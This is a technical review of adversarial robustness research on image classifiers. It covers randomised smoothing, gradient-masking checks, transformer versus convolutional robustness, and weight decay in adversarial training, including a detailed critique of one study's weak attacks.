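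Some of their other tests support the defence. With the filter in place, giving the attack more draws only lowered accuracy from 80.5% to 79.7%. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, left accuracy at 75.7%, and an attack that took its gradients with the noise off left it at 75.8%. A similar noise-free attack had broken stochastic activation pruning, so the 75.8% result is some evidence for this defence. However, Square Attack averaged each score over only 20 draws, and the noise-free attack took only 20 steps and used an approximate gradient for the filter. The reported robustness could be partly real, but an attack with far more draws would be a better test.

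There is less evidence on transformers. *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness* (2026) describes a vision transformer for CIFAR-10 with noise added after its first block. Clean accuracy fell steadily as noise increased, while accuracy under PGD was highest at an intermediate noise level, as in the study's convolutional networks. The transformer experiment had no comparison with adversarial training and no transferred attacks.

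### Certified smoothing and random attention

Randomised smoothing also adds noise at test time, but its protection does not depend on confusing the attacker. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to many copies of the image, classifies each copy and returns the class with the most votes. If the winning class has a probability $p$ above one half, no change with an L2 length below

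$$\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the result, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The reason is that the clouds of noisy copies around two nearby images largely overlap, so the probabilities for the two images can't differ by much. With $\sigma=0.25$ and $p=0.977$, the guaranteed radius is 0.5. In practice the defender estimates $p$ from a sample and uses a cautious lower bound. The guarantee covers every attack within the radius, including ones that nobody has invented yet.

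This guarantee requires many passes through the network for each prediction, and the noise lowers accuracy. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (Dhar, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports that standard randomized smoothing with $\sigma=0.25$ classified 75.3% of CIFAR-10 images correctly and certified 43.4% at an L2 radius of 0.5. That radius protects against an L∞ attack only up to about 2.3/255, well short of the usual 8/255.

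Dhar and colleagues also put randomness inside convolutional networks. They replaced each convolution with three parallel branches that contain random filters and a random "attention" signal, and they limited how much each branch can magnify a change. The attention signal is added to the features and is not the self-attention used in transformers. With $\sigma=0.25$, their method classified 85.4% of images correctly and certified 56.7% at a radius of 0.5, compared with 51.4% certified by the best earlier method in their comparison.

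The guarantees at larger radii are harder to trust. Dhar and colleagues report 8.5% certified accuracy at a radius of 2.0 with $\sigma=0.25$. Ordinary smoothing could certify that radius only if the winning class lost fewer than about one vote in $10^{15}$, so these certificates presumably rely on the paper's other guarantee, a bound on how much the whole network can magnify a change. The paper states a bound of 2 for each block and also for any stack of blocks, but the first bound doesn't imply the second, because $n$ blocks that each double a change can together multiply it by $2^n$.

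## The claim that a regularised vision transformer needs no adversarial training

Dingeto and Kim (2024), in *Comparative Study of Adversarial Defenses*, compared weight penalties with adversarial training in both kinds of network. They concluded that a vision transformer with a suitable penalty is robust without adversarial training, and reported 82.2% accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images. However, their attacks on CIFAR-10 hardly lowered the accuracy of any network they tested, including the undefended ones. Taken at face value, 82.2% would be the best robust accuracy on the dataset by a wide margin, from a technique that needs almost no extra computation.

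### The experiment

The transformer took CIFAR-10 images enlarged to 72 by 72 pixels, split them into 144 patches and passed them through 26 blocks. The convolutional network had three convolutions, with 16, 32 and 64 filters, followed by two fully connected layers of 256 units. Dingeto and Kim trained both for 100 epochs, with or without an elastic net penalty with a factor of 10⁻⁴, 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻⁶. They then attacked each network with FGSM, PGD and the momentum iterative method, which takes repeated steps like PGD but follows a running average of the gradients. The "attacked" figures below are averages over the three attacks.

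| Network | Defence | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 attacked | CIFAR-100 clean | CIFAR-100 attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | none | 74.2% | 73.0% | 55.0% | 39.5% |
| Convolutional | adversarial training | 61.2% | 76.5% | 42.8% | 42.2% |
| Convolutional | penalty, 10⁻⁶ | 72.5% | 71.0% | 35.6% | 35.6% |
| Convolutional | penalty, 10⁻⁵ | 74.7% | 73.8% | 34.9% | 35.4% |
| Convolutional | penalty, 10⁻⁴ | 71.1% | 69.3% | 34.0% | 33.9% |
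| Transformer | none | 83.0% | 80.1% | 53.9% | 49.9% |
| Transformer | adversarial training | 83.4% | 81.9% | 45.7% | 51.7% |
| Transformer | penalty, 10⁻⁶ | 84.0% | 82.2% | 34.9% | 35.3% |
| Transformer | penalty, 10⁻⁵ | 83.6% | 81.2% | 54.6% | 52.8% |
| Transformer | penalty, 10⁻⁴ | 81.9% | 79.5% | 49.7% | 47.7% |

On CIFAR-10, the penalised transformer's best score is 0.3 percentage points higher than the adversarially trained transformer's. This difference means very little, because with 10,000 test images, chance can move a score near 82% by about 0.7 points either way. The gain over the undefended transformer is larger, at 2.1 points, but about half of it is an increase in clean accuracy. The gain also shrinks as the penalty grows, and with a penalty of 10⁻⁴ the transformer did worse than with none.

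Dingeto and Kim's results contradict their statement that regularisation also beat adversarial training in the convolutional network, where it did worse at every factor on both datasets. The transformer's results on CIFAR-100 are stranger still, because a factor of 10⁻⁶ lowered its clean accuracy by 19 points while a penalty ten times stronger slightly improved it. A weight penalty does not ordinarily have this effect. The 10⁻⁶ figures are almost identical to those of one of the convolutional networks, so they may be a copying error, though a failed training run is also possible.

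### Attacks that left undefended networks standing

RobustBench, the public leaderboard for AutoAttack results, lists one network with ordinary training for reference. It classifies 94.78% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly and 0.0% under AutoAttack at 8/255. Under Dingeto and Kim's attacks, their undefended convolutional network lost 1.2 points of accuracy and their undefended transformer lost 2.9. A ResNet-50 tested for comparison fell only from 76.5% to 74.0%. On CIFAR-100, the undefended convolutional network lost 15.5 points, the largest drop on either dataset, but still classified 39.5% of images correctly.

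Like other networks, an undefended vision transformer can lose almost all its accuracy under attack. *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness* describes one that reached over 98% on clean CIFAR-10 images and only a few percent under attack. An attack that leaves an undefended network at 80% accuracy is too weak to show whether a defence works.

The most likely reason is that the perturbations were tiny, but Dingeto and Kim do not state an $\varepsilon$ for their CIFAR tests. They describe the attacks by a parameter $\alpha$, a letter that usually stands for PGD's step size. It ran from 0.1 to 0.3 when they generated training examples, and they label the adversarially trained networks "α ≤ 1.4" in their results. If $\alpha$ was the limit on each pixel's change, the strength of the attacks depends on the pixel scale. On a scale from 0 to 1, a limit of 0.1 would be more than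 three times the standard 8/255, and 1.4 would let the attacker replace the whole image. No known network would keep 80% accuracy against that. On a scale from 0 to 255, a limit of 1.4 would be less than a fifth of the standard one, and 0.3 would be less than a third of one brightness level. The second reading fits the results much better, but it is a guess.

In four of the twenty pairs in the table, accuracy is higher on attacked images than on clean ones. Those attacked figures can't be worst-case accuracies, which never exceed clean accuracy because an attacker may always submit the original image. The gap is largest for the adversarially trained convolutional network, with 61.2% on clean images and 76.5% on attacked ones.

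One possible cause is that a network trained on attacked images can learn to recognise the correct label from the perturbation itself, since gradient attacks use that label to choose which way to change each pixel. The network would then do better on images from the same attack than on clean ones, and a different attack would probably still fool it. Dingeto and Kim might also have measured the two accuracies on different sets of images. In either case, the 76.5% would not be a measure of robustness.

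### The best results under AutoAttack

The 82.2% is not comparable to a RobustBench score. It is an average over three attacks of unknown perturbation size, whereas a RobustBench score is the share of images that a model classifies correctly under every attack in AutoAttack at a perturbation size of 8/255. The RobustBench leaderboard still shows how hard the standard test is.

In April 2026 the list's top entry was a very large wide residual network from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024). It was adversarially trained with the help of 300 million synthetic images and scored 73.71%. The best transformer on the list scored 57.58%.

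Wu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, reported a higher figure that is not on the leaderboard. Their transformer ViT-L/2 reached 74.97% after 10,000 epochs of adversarial training with 50 million synthetic images. When they trained the smaller ViT-B/2 on CIFAR-10's own images alone, it reached 56.9% under 40-step PGD, a weaker test than AutoAttack. A transformer with a light weight penalty, no adversarial training and no extra images is very unlikely to beat these results.

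Robust accuracy also has a ceiling well below 100%. Bartoldson and colleagues showed AutoAttack images to people, who classified about 90% of them correctly, and estimated that the original label no longer fits roughly one attacked image in ten. Their scaling laws level off near 90% too. A true score of 82.2% would therefore close about half of the remaining gap to 90%.

### An uneven comparison

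Even with a strong attack, the experiment would provide little evidence about the effects of penalties or attention, because the networks differ in too many other ways. The convolutional network is shallow and reached only 74% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images, whereas a ResNet-18 reaches about 95% with ordinary training. The transformer has 26 blocks followed by fully connected layers of 2,048 and 1,024 units. If the first of these layers receives all 144 patch vectors, it alone has about 19 million weights, several times as many as the entire convolutional network.

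The baselines that Dingeto and Kim describe as trained "without any regularization" do use dropout. The transformer has a dropout rate of 0.1 in its blocks and 0.5 before its final layers, and the convolutional network has a rate of 0.3. The experiment therefore measures the effect of adding an elastic net to models that already use dropout.

The convolutional network also has batch normalisation after each of its two fully connected layers. Apart from bias terms, multiplying the weights of any convolution by a positive number scales the activations that follow by the same factor, which passes through ReLU and pooling until the first batch normalisation removes it. Every layer except the output layer is therefore scale-invariant. The L2 half of the penalty mostly changes the effective learning rate of these layers, while the L1 half can still change their weights relative to one another.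 The transformer's attention weights are not scale-invariant in this way, so the same penalty has a different effect on them. This could make the two networks respond differently to regularisation even if local and global processing made no difference.

The adversarial training baseline is also weak. Dingeto and Kim cite the standard method of Mądry and colleagues, which attacks the current network at every training step, but they trained on 14,000 images modified by PGD. Their training set was 80% of the data, or 48,000 images for one of the two datasets, so a hundred epochs of the standard method would have produced 4.8 million attacked images, about 340 times as many as they used. If the 14,000 images stayed fixed, the network could learn to classify them and still misclassify new adversarial examples.

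The transformer's clean accuracy rose slightly, from 83.0% to 83.4%, which is a further sign that it never had standard adversarial training. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 96 robust CIFAR-10 networks from the leaderboard with ordinary networks of the same or a similar design. All 96 robust networks were less accurate on clean images, by an average of 7.6 points.

The description of the experiment has other inconsistencies, and a reader could not reproduce it without guessing. Dingeto and Kim give the size of "the complete CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 dataset" as 120,000 images, but each has 60,000. Their transformer has four attention heads in one sentence and six a few sentences later. Their formula for training with the penalty computes the loss on $x+\delta$, which would make it adversarial training with an added penalty, although they present the penalised networks as trained without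 it.

### Global attention as an explanation

Dingeto and Kim suggest that convolution is vulnerable because it processes small neighbourhoods, while attention combines information from the whole image and can ignore misleading local changes. They think regularisation strengthens this ability. The hypothesis is reasonable, but it doesn't fit the attacks they used. FGSM and PGD with an L∞ limit alter pixels across the entire image, and attention lets every altered patch influence all the others from the first block onwards. Their convolutional network isn't purely local either, because its fully connected layers combine all positions.

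Dingeto and Kim's supporting evidence comes from three MNIST digits. In the features of the penalised networks, the average distance between class centres was 2.4 for the transformer and 0.18 for the convolutional network. Under FGSM at $\varepsilon=0.2$, the transformer classified 83.3% of images correctly and the convolutional network 66.7%. The distances aren't directly comparable because each network sets its own feature scale. Multiplying all the features by ten would increase the distance tenfold without making any image harder to attack. The comparison also has no figures for networks without the penalty, so it can't show that the penalty moved the classes apart. The accuracies match five and four correct answers out of six. They could come from a larger test, but Dingeto and Kim don't report the number of test images.

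The hypothesis should hold best against an attack that really is local. In *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) tested an attack that pastes four textured patches over up to a tenth of an ImageNet picture. The small transformer DeiT-S kept 47.7% accuracy and a ResNet-50 only 19.7%. But the transformer had been trained with CutMix, which pastes part of one training image into another, and the ResNet had not. A ResNet-50 trained with CutMix scored 49.1%, so the difference in training explained the transformer's whole advantage.

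### Checks for gradient masking

The easiest check is to attack an undefended network. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, its accuracy should be close to zero. If it isn't, the attack is faulty or too small, and results for the defended network aren't evidence of robustness. Dingeto and Kim's attacks fail this check, so their figures can be explained without gradient masking. If an attack passes, four further checks help to tell whether the defended network is robust or merely has misleading gradients. It makes sense to run them from the simplest to the most demanding.

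One check on the measured accuracy is to run the attack with more steps and restarts. The step size multiplied by the number of steps must be at least $2\varepsilon$, so that a pixel can cross its whole allowed range. Accuracy should fall a little as steps and restarts increase, then level off. If it keeps falling, the earlier figure was too high and the final one is still unknown.

**A different loss.** Cross-entropy gives PGD almost no gradient when the logits are very large. One of AutoAttack's two PGD versions instead maximises

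$$-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\neq y}z_i}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}},$$

where $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the largest and third-largest logits. Multiplying all the logits by a constant changes the top and bottom equally, so it can't hide the gradient. If accuracy is nearly the same under both losses, large logits were probably not protecting the network. If it is much lower under the new one, the cross-entropy result was too optimistic.

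Square Attack and images transferred from another network don't use the network's own gradients. They have less information than PGD, so they should find few adversarial examples that it missed. If they do better than PGD, the gradients are unreliable. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) found that AutoAttack's other two attacks added nothing to its two PGD versions, so the networks in that study pass this test.

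*Auto-ART* (2026) describes a tool that automates this comparison and uses a threshold of 0.15 for the difference between attacks with and without access to the network. If that means 15 percentage points of accuracy, the threshold is lenient. A leaderboard network built around a differential equation would pass, even though it lost seven points to images transferred from the network it was based on.

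At $\varepsilon=0.5$, an attacker can turn every picture grey, so accuracy can be no better than guessing, and a good attack should bring it to zero at a much smaller $\varepsilon$. If accuracy levels off above zero as $\varepsilon$ grows, the attack is failing. A steady fall to zero is a good sign for the attack, but it doesn't prove that the accuracy measured at smaller $\varepsilon$ is correct.

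Stronger tests at about 8/255 showed that the following CIFAR-10 networks were all less robust than they had looked. The second is from *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) and the others are from the leaderboard.

| Network | Earlier result | Stronger test | New result |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-Winners-Take-All, which keeps only the largest activations | 18.50%, AutoAttack | PGD restart and 30 restarts of Square Attack | 7.40% |
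| Wide residual network with fast adversarial training | 51.31%, 50-step PGD | AutoAttack | 42.43% |
| Network with a differential-equation block | 71.28%, AutoAttack | transferred images added | 64.20% |
| MeanSparse, which removes small variations in features | 75.28%, AutoAttack | gradients adapted to the defence | 73.10% |

MeanSparse shows why AutoAttack is not always enough. The method flattens small changes in a network's features, which also removes their gradients, so the stronger attack substitutes the gradient of a smoother function. The network underneath is Bartoldson and colleagues' leader, which scores 73.71% by itself. Under the adapted attack, MeanSparse therefore gave no improvement. (Bunzel still quoted 75.28% as the best result in July 2026.)

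Passing all four checks does not prove robustness, as Popovic and colleagues argued about defences based on noise, but it makes a large hidden failure less likely. Dingeto and Kim did none of these checks. All three of their attacks rely on the network's own gradients, they do not report steps or restarts, and averaging results across the attacks hides which one was most effective.

### Whether transformers start out more robust

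Dingeto and Kim relied on earlier reports that transformers resist attacks better than convolutional networks even without a defence. The main one is *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers*, by Shao, Shi and colleagues (2021). They took publicly available ImageNet networks as their designers had trained them and attacked a thousand test images with AutoAttack at several L∞ perturbation limits.

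| Network | ε = 0.001 | ε = 0.003 | ε = 0.005 | Clean images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 with sharpness-aware training | 59.8% | 26.0% | 8.4% | 76.7% |
| ViT-S/16 | 48.1% | 6.0% | 0.5% | 77.6% |
| ViT-B/16 | 39.8% | 5.4% | 0.6% | 75.7% |
| Mixer-B/16 | 34.5% | 3.8% | 0.0% | 73.8% |
| ConvNeXt-S | 15.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 82.7% |
| ResNet-50 | 13.2% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 77.6% |
| Swin-S/4 | 7.9% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 81.8% |

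At the smallest limit, 0.001, the plain transformers have a large lead. But that is only about a quarter of one brightness level, and an ordinary image file stores whole levels, so rounding would erase a change that small. At 0.005, just over one level, the two plain transformers in the table fall to about half a percent. At 0.01 none of the seven networks scores above 0.1%, so the transformers' advantage is gone well before 8/255.

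The table is also evidence against attention as the cause. Swin, a transformer that applies attention within small windows, did worse than the ResNet, while the Mixer, which has no attention, did far better. Training matters too. Sharpness-aware training looks for weights whose neighbours also have a low loss. The ViT-B/16 trained that way scored 20 points higher than the ordinary one, although, unlike the ordinary one, it was not pretrained on a larger dataset.

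The choice of attack can reverse the models' ranking. Under 40-step PGD at the same limit, Swin scored 40.0% and the ResNet 28.2%, but AutoAttack reduced these scores to 7.9% and 13.2%.

Shao and colleagues attribute the difference to convolutional networks relying more on edges and textures, which they call high-frequency features and which small perturbations easily disturb. To test this, they generated PGD perturbations and removed either the fine or the broad patterns from them. With only the fine patterns left, at $\varepsilon=0.01$, ViT-B/16 kept 33.4% accuracy and the ResNet 3.3%. With only the broad patterns left, ViT-B/16 kept 55.8% and the ResNet 59.0%. Adding convolutional layers in front of the transformer also made it less robust, which fits the explanation. But they filtered the perturbations after generating them, so these were not the worst perturbations of each kind. Under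 the unfiltered attack, both networks fell below 1% accuracy.

Randomised smoothing gives some evidence that doesn't depend on an attack. With a noise-removing network in front, ViT-S/16 had 39.7% certified accuracy at an L2 radius of 0.5, compared with 26.8% for ResNet-50 and 34.8% for ConvNeXt-S. Gradient masking can't produce this difference. But Shao and colleagues found it harder to train the noise remover for the ResNets, so the figures partly measure how well the noise remover suited each network. On images of this size, this radius protects against L∞ changes only up to about 0.0013, the same range in which the transformers led under attack.

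Bai and colleagues objected that such comparisons set large, heavily trained transformers against small convolutional networks. They compared DeiT-S, with 22 million weights, to a ResNet-50 with 25 million. Both trained on ImageNet for 100 epochs and reached almost the same clean accuracy, 76.8% and 76.9%. Under AutoAttack at 0.001, the transformer scored 22.1% and the ResNet 17.8%, a lead of 4.3 points instead of the 35 that separated Shao and colleagues' ViT-S/16 from their ResNet-50. At 4/255, both scored 0.0%. The recipes still differed, since DeiT-S used AdamW and strong image augmentation while the ResNet used gradient descent with momentum and only weight decay. The remaining 4.3 points may therefore not come from the architecture. (After adversarial training the two were level, once the ResNet adopted the transformer's activation function.)

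A distilled version of DeiT-S, trained partly on another network's outputs, scored 43.1% in Shao and colleagues' test, almost twice the score of Bai and colleagues' DeiT-S at the same limit. Bai and colleagues had shortened the usual training from 300 epochs to 100 and dropped stochastic depth and two forms of augmentation. Those regularisers might explain some of the gap, but the longer training, the distillation and the different test images are equally possible causes. Even if regularisation explained the whole gap, the gain would apply to perturbations of just a quarter of a brightness level.

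In Robust ART, Tang and colleagues ranked 49 architectures, training them all for the same number of epochs with the same augmentation. Transformers were the most robust to adversarial attacks, followed by Mixers and then convolutional networks. The top five under AutoAttack were all transformers: ViTAE-S, ViT-B/32, DeiT-B, ViT-B/16 and ViTAE-T. This is better evidence for a transformer advantage than Shao and colleagues' mixed collection, but the optimisers still differed, and the ranking changed with the attack and its strength. ViTs were more robust than ResNets under AutoAttack but less robust under FGSM. DeiT was more robust than ResNeXt, a relative of ResNet, under PGD at 0.5/255 but less robust at 2/255.

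Networks of the same kind also varied a lot. Two convolutional networks with nearly the same size and clean accuracy, WRN-101-2 and RepVGG-B3, scored 36.6% and 23.7% under PGD at the smallest limit. Swin again behaved more like a convolutional network than like a ViT. Whether an undefended network is a transformer or convolutional is therefore a poor predictor of its robustness.

Part of the confusion comes from also using "robustness" for resistance to random corruption, which is different from resistance to an attacker who searches for the worst perturbation. Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding The Robustness in Vision Transformers*, found that Gaussian noise fades more as it passes through a transformer's attention blocks than it does in a ResNet-50. They argue that attention groups similar patches and filters out the noise, while acknowledging that ConvNeXt competes well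 without attention. Bai and colleagues also found that DeiT-S handled corrupted images much better than ResNet-50. Tang and colleagues found that convolutional networks handled corruption better than transformers, but their baseline transformers lacked the strong augmentation that DeiT-S had.

More recent work has moved away from the early claims. The 2026 review *In Transformer We Trust?* concludes that vision transformers are as vulnerable to adversarial attacks as convolutional networks, though they fail in different ways. Transformers cope better with local texture noise but are more vulnerable to small changes in an image's phase, the part of its frequency description that determines where shapes and edges lie. An attacker who knows the type of network can choose the perturbation accordingly.

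## Weight decay in adversarially trained convolutional networks

None of the regularisers discussed so far protects an ordinarily trained network against a strong attack at 8/255. Adversarial training gives partial protection but has its own kind of overfitting. Weight decay is the traditional remedy for overfitting, and most published recipes for adversarial training already include it. The coefficient affects robust accuracy much more than clean accuracy, but raising it does not eliminate the overfitting.

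### Robust overfitting

In ordinary training, engineers usually train for as long as they can, because test accuracy keeps improving or levels off. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, showed that longer adversarial training can instead make a network less robust on test images. They trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs against ten-step PGD at 8/255, and divided the learning rate by ten at epochs 100 and 150. Shortly after the first drop, the network's robust error, the share of attacked test images it got wrong, was 43.2%. Its error on attacked training images then kept falling, while its robust test error rose to 51.4% by the end of training. Clean test error improved slightly over the same period, from 13.9% to 13.4%, so an engineer monitoring only clean accuracy would not have detected the loss of robustness.

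They called this robust overfitting and found it on every dataset they tried. Robust error rose from 39.0% to 45.6% on SVHN and from 71.9% to 78.6% on CIFAR-100. Lowering the learning rate more smoothly did not prevent it, and it worsened the best robust error reached during training.

The simplest remedy is early stopping. Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 training images, attacked them throughout training, and kept the weights that did best on them. Early stopping also changed how other defences compared with standard adversarial training. TRADES, a popular variant, penalises the difference between the network's predictions for a clean image and its attacked version. Its designers had reported a robust error of 43.4%, which looked like a clear advance, but their code stopped training just after the learning rate dropped. When Rice and colleagues ran it to the end, the error was 50.6%.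 Standard adversarial training reached 42.3% under the same attack when the best checkpoint was chosen in the same way.

### Weight penalties compared with early stopping

Rice and colleagues then tested whether other remedies for overfitting could replace early stopping. They used a smaller network, a pre-activation ResNet-18, and tuned each method separately. The methods included cutout, which hides a square of each training image, and mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels.

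| Method | Robust error at the end | Robust error at the best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping | 46.9% | 46.7% |
| L1 penalty | 53.0% | 48.6% |
| L2 penalty | 55.2% | 46.4% |
| Cutout | 48.8% | 46.7% |
| Mixup | 49.1% | 46.3% |
| Extra unlabelled images | 47.1% | 40.2% |

At its best checkpoint, the network with the L2 penalty was as robust as any other network trained without extra images, but it lost almost nine points as training continued. Its advantage of 0.3 points over the best early-stopped checkpoint is a difference of 30 test images, too few to show that a stronger penalty improves on early stopping. Penalty coefficients of 0.5 and above removed robust overfitting, but only because they kept the network from fitting the training images well.

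The early-stopped network already had a weight decay of 0.0005, so the experiment compares early stopping with a retuned penalty, rather than weight decay with none. The difference between the 55.2% and the 51.4% from the first experiment is not evidence that the L2 penalty made overfitting worse, because the 51.4% comes from the wide network, and wide networks typically have a robust error about 3.5 points lower than this ResNet-18.

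The paper also reports the L2 result inconsistently. The best coefficient is 0.05 in the text but 0.005 in a figure caption. An appendix gives the final error as 51.4%, but it also lists a rise of 8.8 points from the best checkpoint, which fits a final error of 55.2%. The 51.4% may have been copied by mistake from the wide network's results.

### How much the coefficient matters

The choice of weight decay still matters with early stopping. In *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020) compared three common weight decay coefficients on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. They trained wide residual networks, including WRN-34-10 and the twice-as-wide WRN-34-20, for 110 epochs and applied early stopping by keeping the checkpoint with the best accuracy under ten-step PGD.

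| Network | Weight decay | Clean accuracy | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-34-10 | 0.0001 | 85.9% | 49.5% | 46.4% |
| WRN-34-10 | 0.0002 | 86.1% | 52.1% | 48.7% |
| WRN-34-10 | 0.0005 | 86.1% | 56.6% | 52.2% |
| WRN-34-20 | 0.0001 | 86.2% | 49.7% | 47.6% |
| WRN-34-20 | 0.0002 | 86.7% | 51.4% | 49.0% |
| WRN-34-20 | 0.0005 | 87.0% | 57.6% | 53.3% |

Reducing the weight decay coefficient from the largest value to the smallest lowered accuracy by more than seven points under PGD and almost six under AutoAttack. Clean accuracy changed by less than one point.

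Differences in weight decay can seriously distort comparisons between defences. Pang and colleagues found that, of 21 published methods, four used a weight decay of 0.0001, nine used 0.0002 and eight used 0.0005. A new defence trained with 0.0005 has an advantage of about 3.5 points under AutoAttack over standard adversarial training with 0.0002, even if the new idea contributes nothing. In their leaderboard comparison at 8/255, the six best methods without extra data were within 1.6 points of each other. To rank such methods fairly, an experimenter would have to train them all with the same decay or tune the decay for each one with equal care.

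Pang and colleagues retrained TRADES with a weight decay of 0.0005 instead of 0.0002 and a perturbation limit of 0.031. Its accuracy under AutoAttack averaged 54.3% over five runs, higher than every other entry in their comparison at that limit. This was 2.4 points above their own run with the original weight decay, which scored 51.9%, but only 1.2 points above the originally released TRADES network, which scored 53.1%.

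Raising weight decay from 0.0002 to 0.0005 helped less in two faster forms of adversarial training, adding 1.1 and 1.4 points of accuracy under AutoAttack. The gains may have been smaller because these runs lasted only 15 and 24 epochs, which left less time to overfit.

Timing explains part of the larger coefficient's advantage, because networks with less decay learned faster at first and began to overfit sooner. To allow for this, Pang and colleagues lowered the learning rate at epoch 40 for the two smaller coefficients, just before overfitting began. Those networks matched the clean accuracy of the network trained with a coefficient of 0.0005 but were still less robust.

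Scale invariance may explain this, since less decay means a lower effective learning rate. In Rice and colleagues' experiments, lowering the learning rate also set off robust overfitting. They found that the initial learning rate has a best value too. On the ResNet-18, the best robust error was 47.4% at a rate of 0.06, 46.7% at 0.1 and 51.0% at 0.5. But weight decay also shrinks the logits through the last layer, and neither study separated this effect from that of the learning rate.

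### Adaptive weight decay

Ghiasi, Shafahi and Ardekani (2022), in *Improving Robustness with Adaptive Weight Decay*, let the coefficient change during training. With a small fixed coefficient, their networks overfitted. With a large one, the networks could not fit the training images. Their method recalculates the coefficient at every step from the length of the loss gradient and the length of the weights:

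$$\lambda_t=\lambda_a\,\frac{\|\nabla L\|}{\|w_t\|},\qquad w_{t+1}=w_t-\eta\,\big(\nabla L+\bar\lambda_t\,w_t\big).$$

Here $\bar\lambda_t$ is a running average that gives the newest value a weight of 0.9. The length of the decay term stays at about the same fraction of the gradient's length, which is 2.2% at the paper's usual setting of $\lambda_a=0.022$. The extra computation is negligible because training already computes the gradient.

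They trained with seven-step PGD, held out 10% of the training images for early stopping, and tried up to twice as many values for the fixed weight decay coefficient as for the adaptive one. They used WRN-28-10 for the first three datasets in the table and ResNet-18 for the rest, and measured all robust accuracies with AutoAttack at 8/255.

| Dataset | Fixed, clean | Adaptive, clean | Fixed, robust | Adaptive, robust |
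|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 84.3% | 87.1% | 45.2% | 50.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 60.2% | 61.4% | 22.5% | 27.2% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 47.9% | 48.5% | 16.7% | 19.7% |
| SVHN | 92.0% | 93.0% | 44.2% | 47.1% |
| FashionMNIST | 84.0% | 85.4% | 78.7% | 79.2% |
| Flowers | 91.0% | 90.4% | 32.4% | 39.2% |

(The text of the paper gives the CIFAR-100 gain as 5.08 points, but the scores in its own table differ by 4.62.)

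These are large gains for so small a change, but the baseline is weak. Pang and colleagues' WRN-34-10 reached 52.2% on CIFAR-10 with a fixed coefficient, higher than the adaptive result. The networks differ slightly, and Ghiasi and colleagues trained on fewer images, but the learning rate schedule probably matters too. Ghiasi and colleagues lowered the rate smoothly over 200 epochs, and Rice and colleagues had found that the best checkpoint is worse with a smooth schedule than with a single sudden drop.

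The adaptive method's advantage also depends on the length of training. In a separate set of CIFAR-10 runs, the fixed coefficient scored 48.0% after 50 epochs, 46.6% after 100, 45.7% after 200 and 44.5% after 300. The adaptive method scored 49.5%, 51.2%, 50.0% and 48.8%. Its advantage was only 1.5 points in the shortest runs and over four points in the others. Adaptive decay therefore seems most useful as protection against training for too long. The gain also varied with the strength of the attack and was half a point at 2/255.

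Ghiasi and colleagues' own explanation is that adaptive decay keeps the two goals of training in balance. An idealised calculation suggests a more specific one. Suppose that every layer is scale-invariant, and let $\eta'$ be the learning rate after allowing for momentum, which makes it ten times $\eta$ at the usual momentum of 0.9. Once the weights have reached their equilibrium length, they turn at a rate of

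$$\text{fixed:}\quad \frac{\eta'\|\nabla L\|}{\|w\|}\approx\sqrt{2\eta'\lambda},\qquad\qquad \text{adaptive:}\quad \frac{\eta'\|\nabla L\|}{\|w\|}\approx 2\lambda_a .$$

At the initial learning rate of 0.1, the best fixed coefficient for CIFAR-10 (0.00089) gives a rate of 0.042, and the best adaptive one (0.022) gives almost the same rate, 0.044. When the learning rate has fallen to a hundredth of its initial value, the fixed coefficient gives a rate of at most 0.004. The adaptive one still gives 0.044, because the weights keep shrinking and this offsets the lower learning rate.

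Adaptive decay may therefore work by postponing the fall in the effective learning rate, and with it robust overfitting, until very near the end of training. This would also explain why the total length of the weights ended at only 7.1 on CIFAR-10, compared with 35.6 for the fixed coefficient, and why the method was less sensitive to the learning rate in ordinary training. But some layers in real networks are not scale-invariant, and Ghiasi and colleagues did not measure how fast the weights changed direction.

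One of their other arguments is less convincing. They measured the loss that the fixed method minimises, including the penalty, and found that it was often lower for the adaptive network (0.08 compared with 0.58 on CIFAR-10). They suggest that adaptive decay is better at optimisation. But the penalty accounts for about 0.56 of the 0.58, and shrinking scale-invariant weights reduces the penalty without changing any predictions. The loss without the penalty is more informative. On CIFAR-100 it is about 0.01 for the fixed coefficient and 1.47 for the adaptive one, so only the network with the fixed coefficient had fitted its training images almost perfectly.

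Ghiasi and colleagues also combined adaptive weight decay with ASAM, a form of sharpness-aware training. On CIFAR-10, a WRN-32-10 trained this way reached 54.0% accuracy under AutoAttack. On CIFAR-100, ASAM scored 22.6% with the fixed decay coefficient that had been best without ASAM, 26.4% after they retuned the coefficient, and 29.5% with adaptive decay. Without the retuning, the comparison would have been unfair, because adaptive decay would have seemed to add seven points instead of three.

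### Weight drift in one-step adversarial training

*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* describes catastrophic overfitting, a failure that weight decay is unlikely to prevent. It occurs in fast adversarial training, which uses a single FGSM step for each batch instead of several PGD steps. In one run, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% within one epoch, although the network still resisted FGSM. Unlike robust overfitting, catastrophic overfitting can be detected on the training images, because a stronger attack succeeds on them too.

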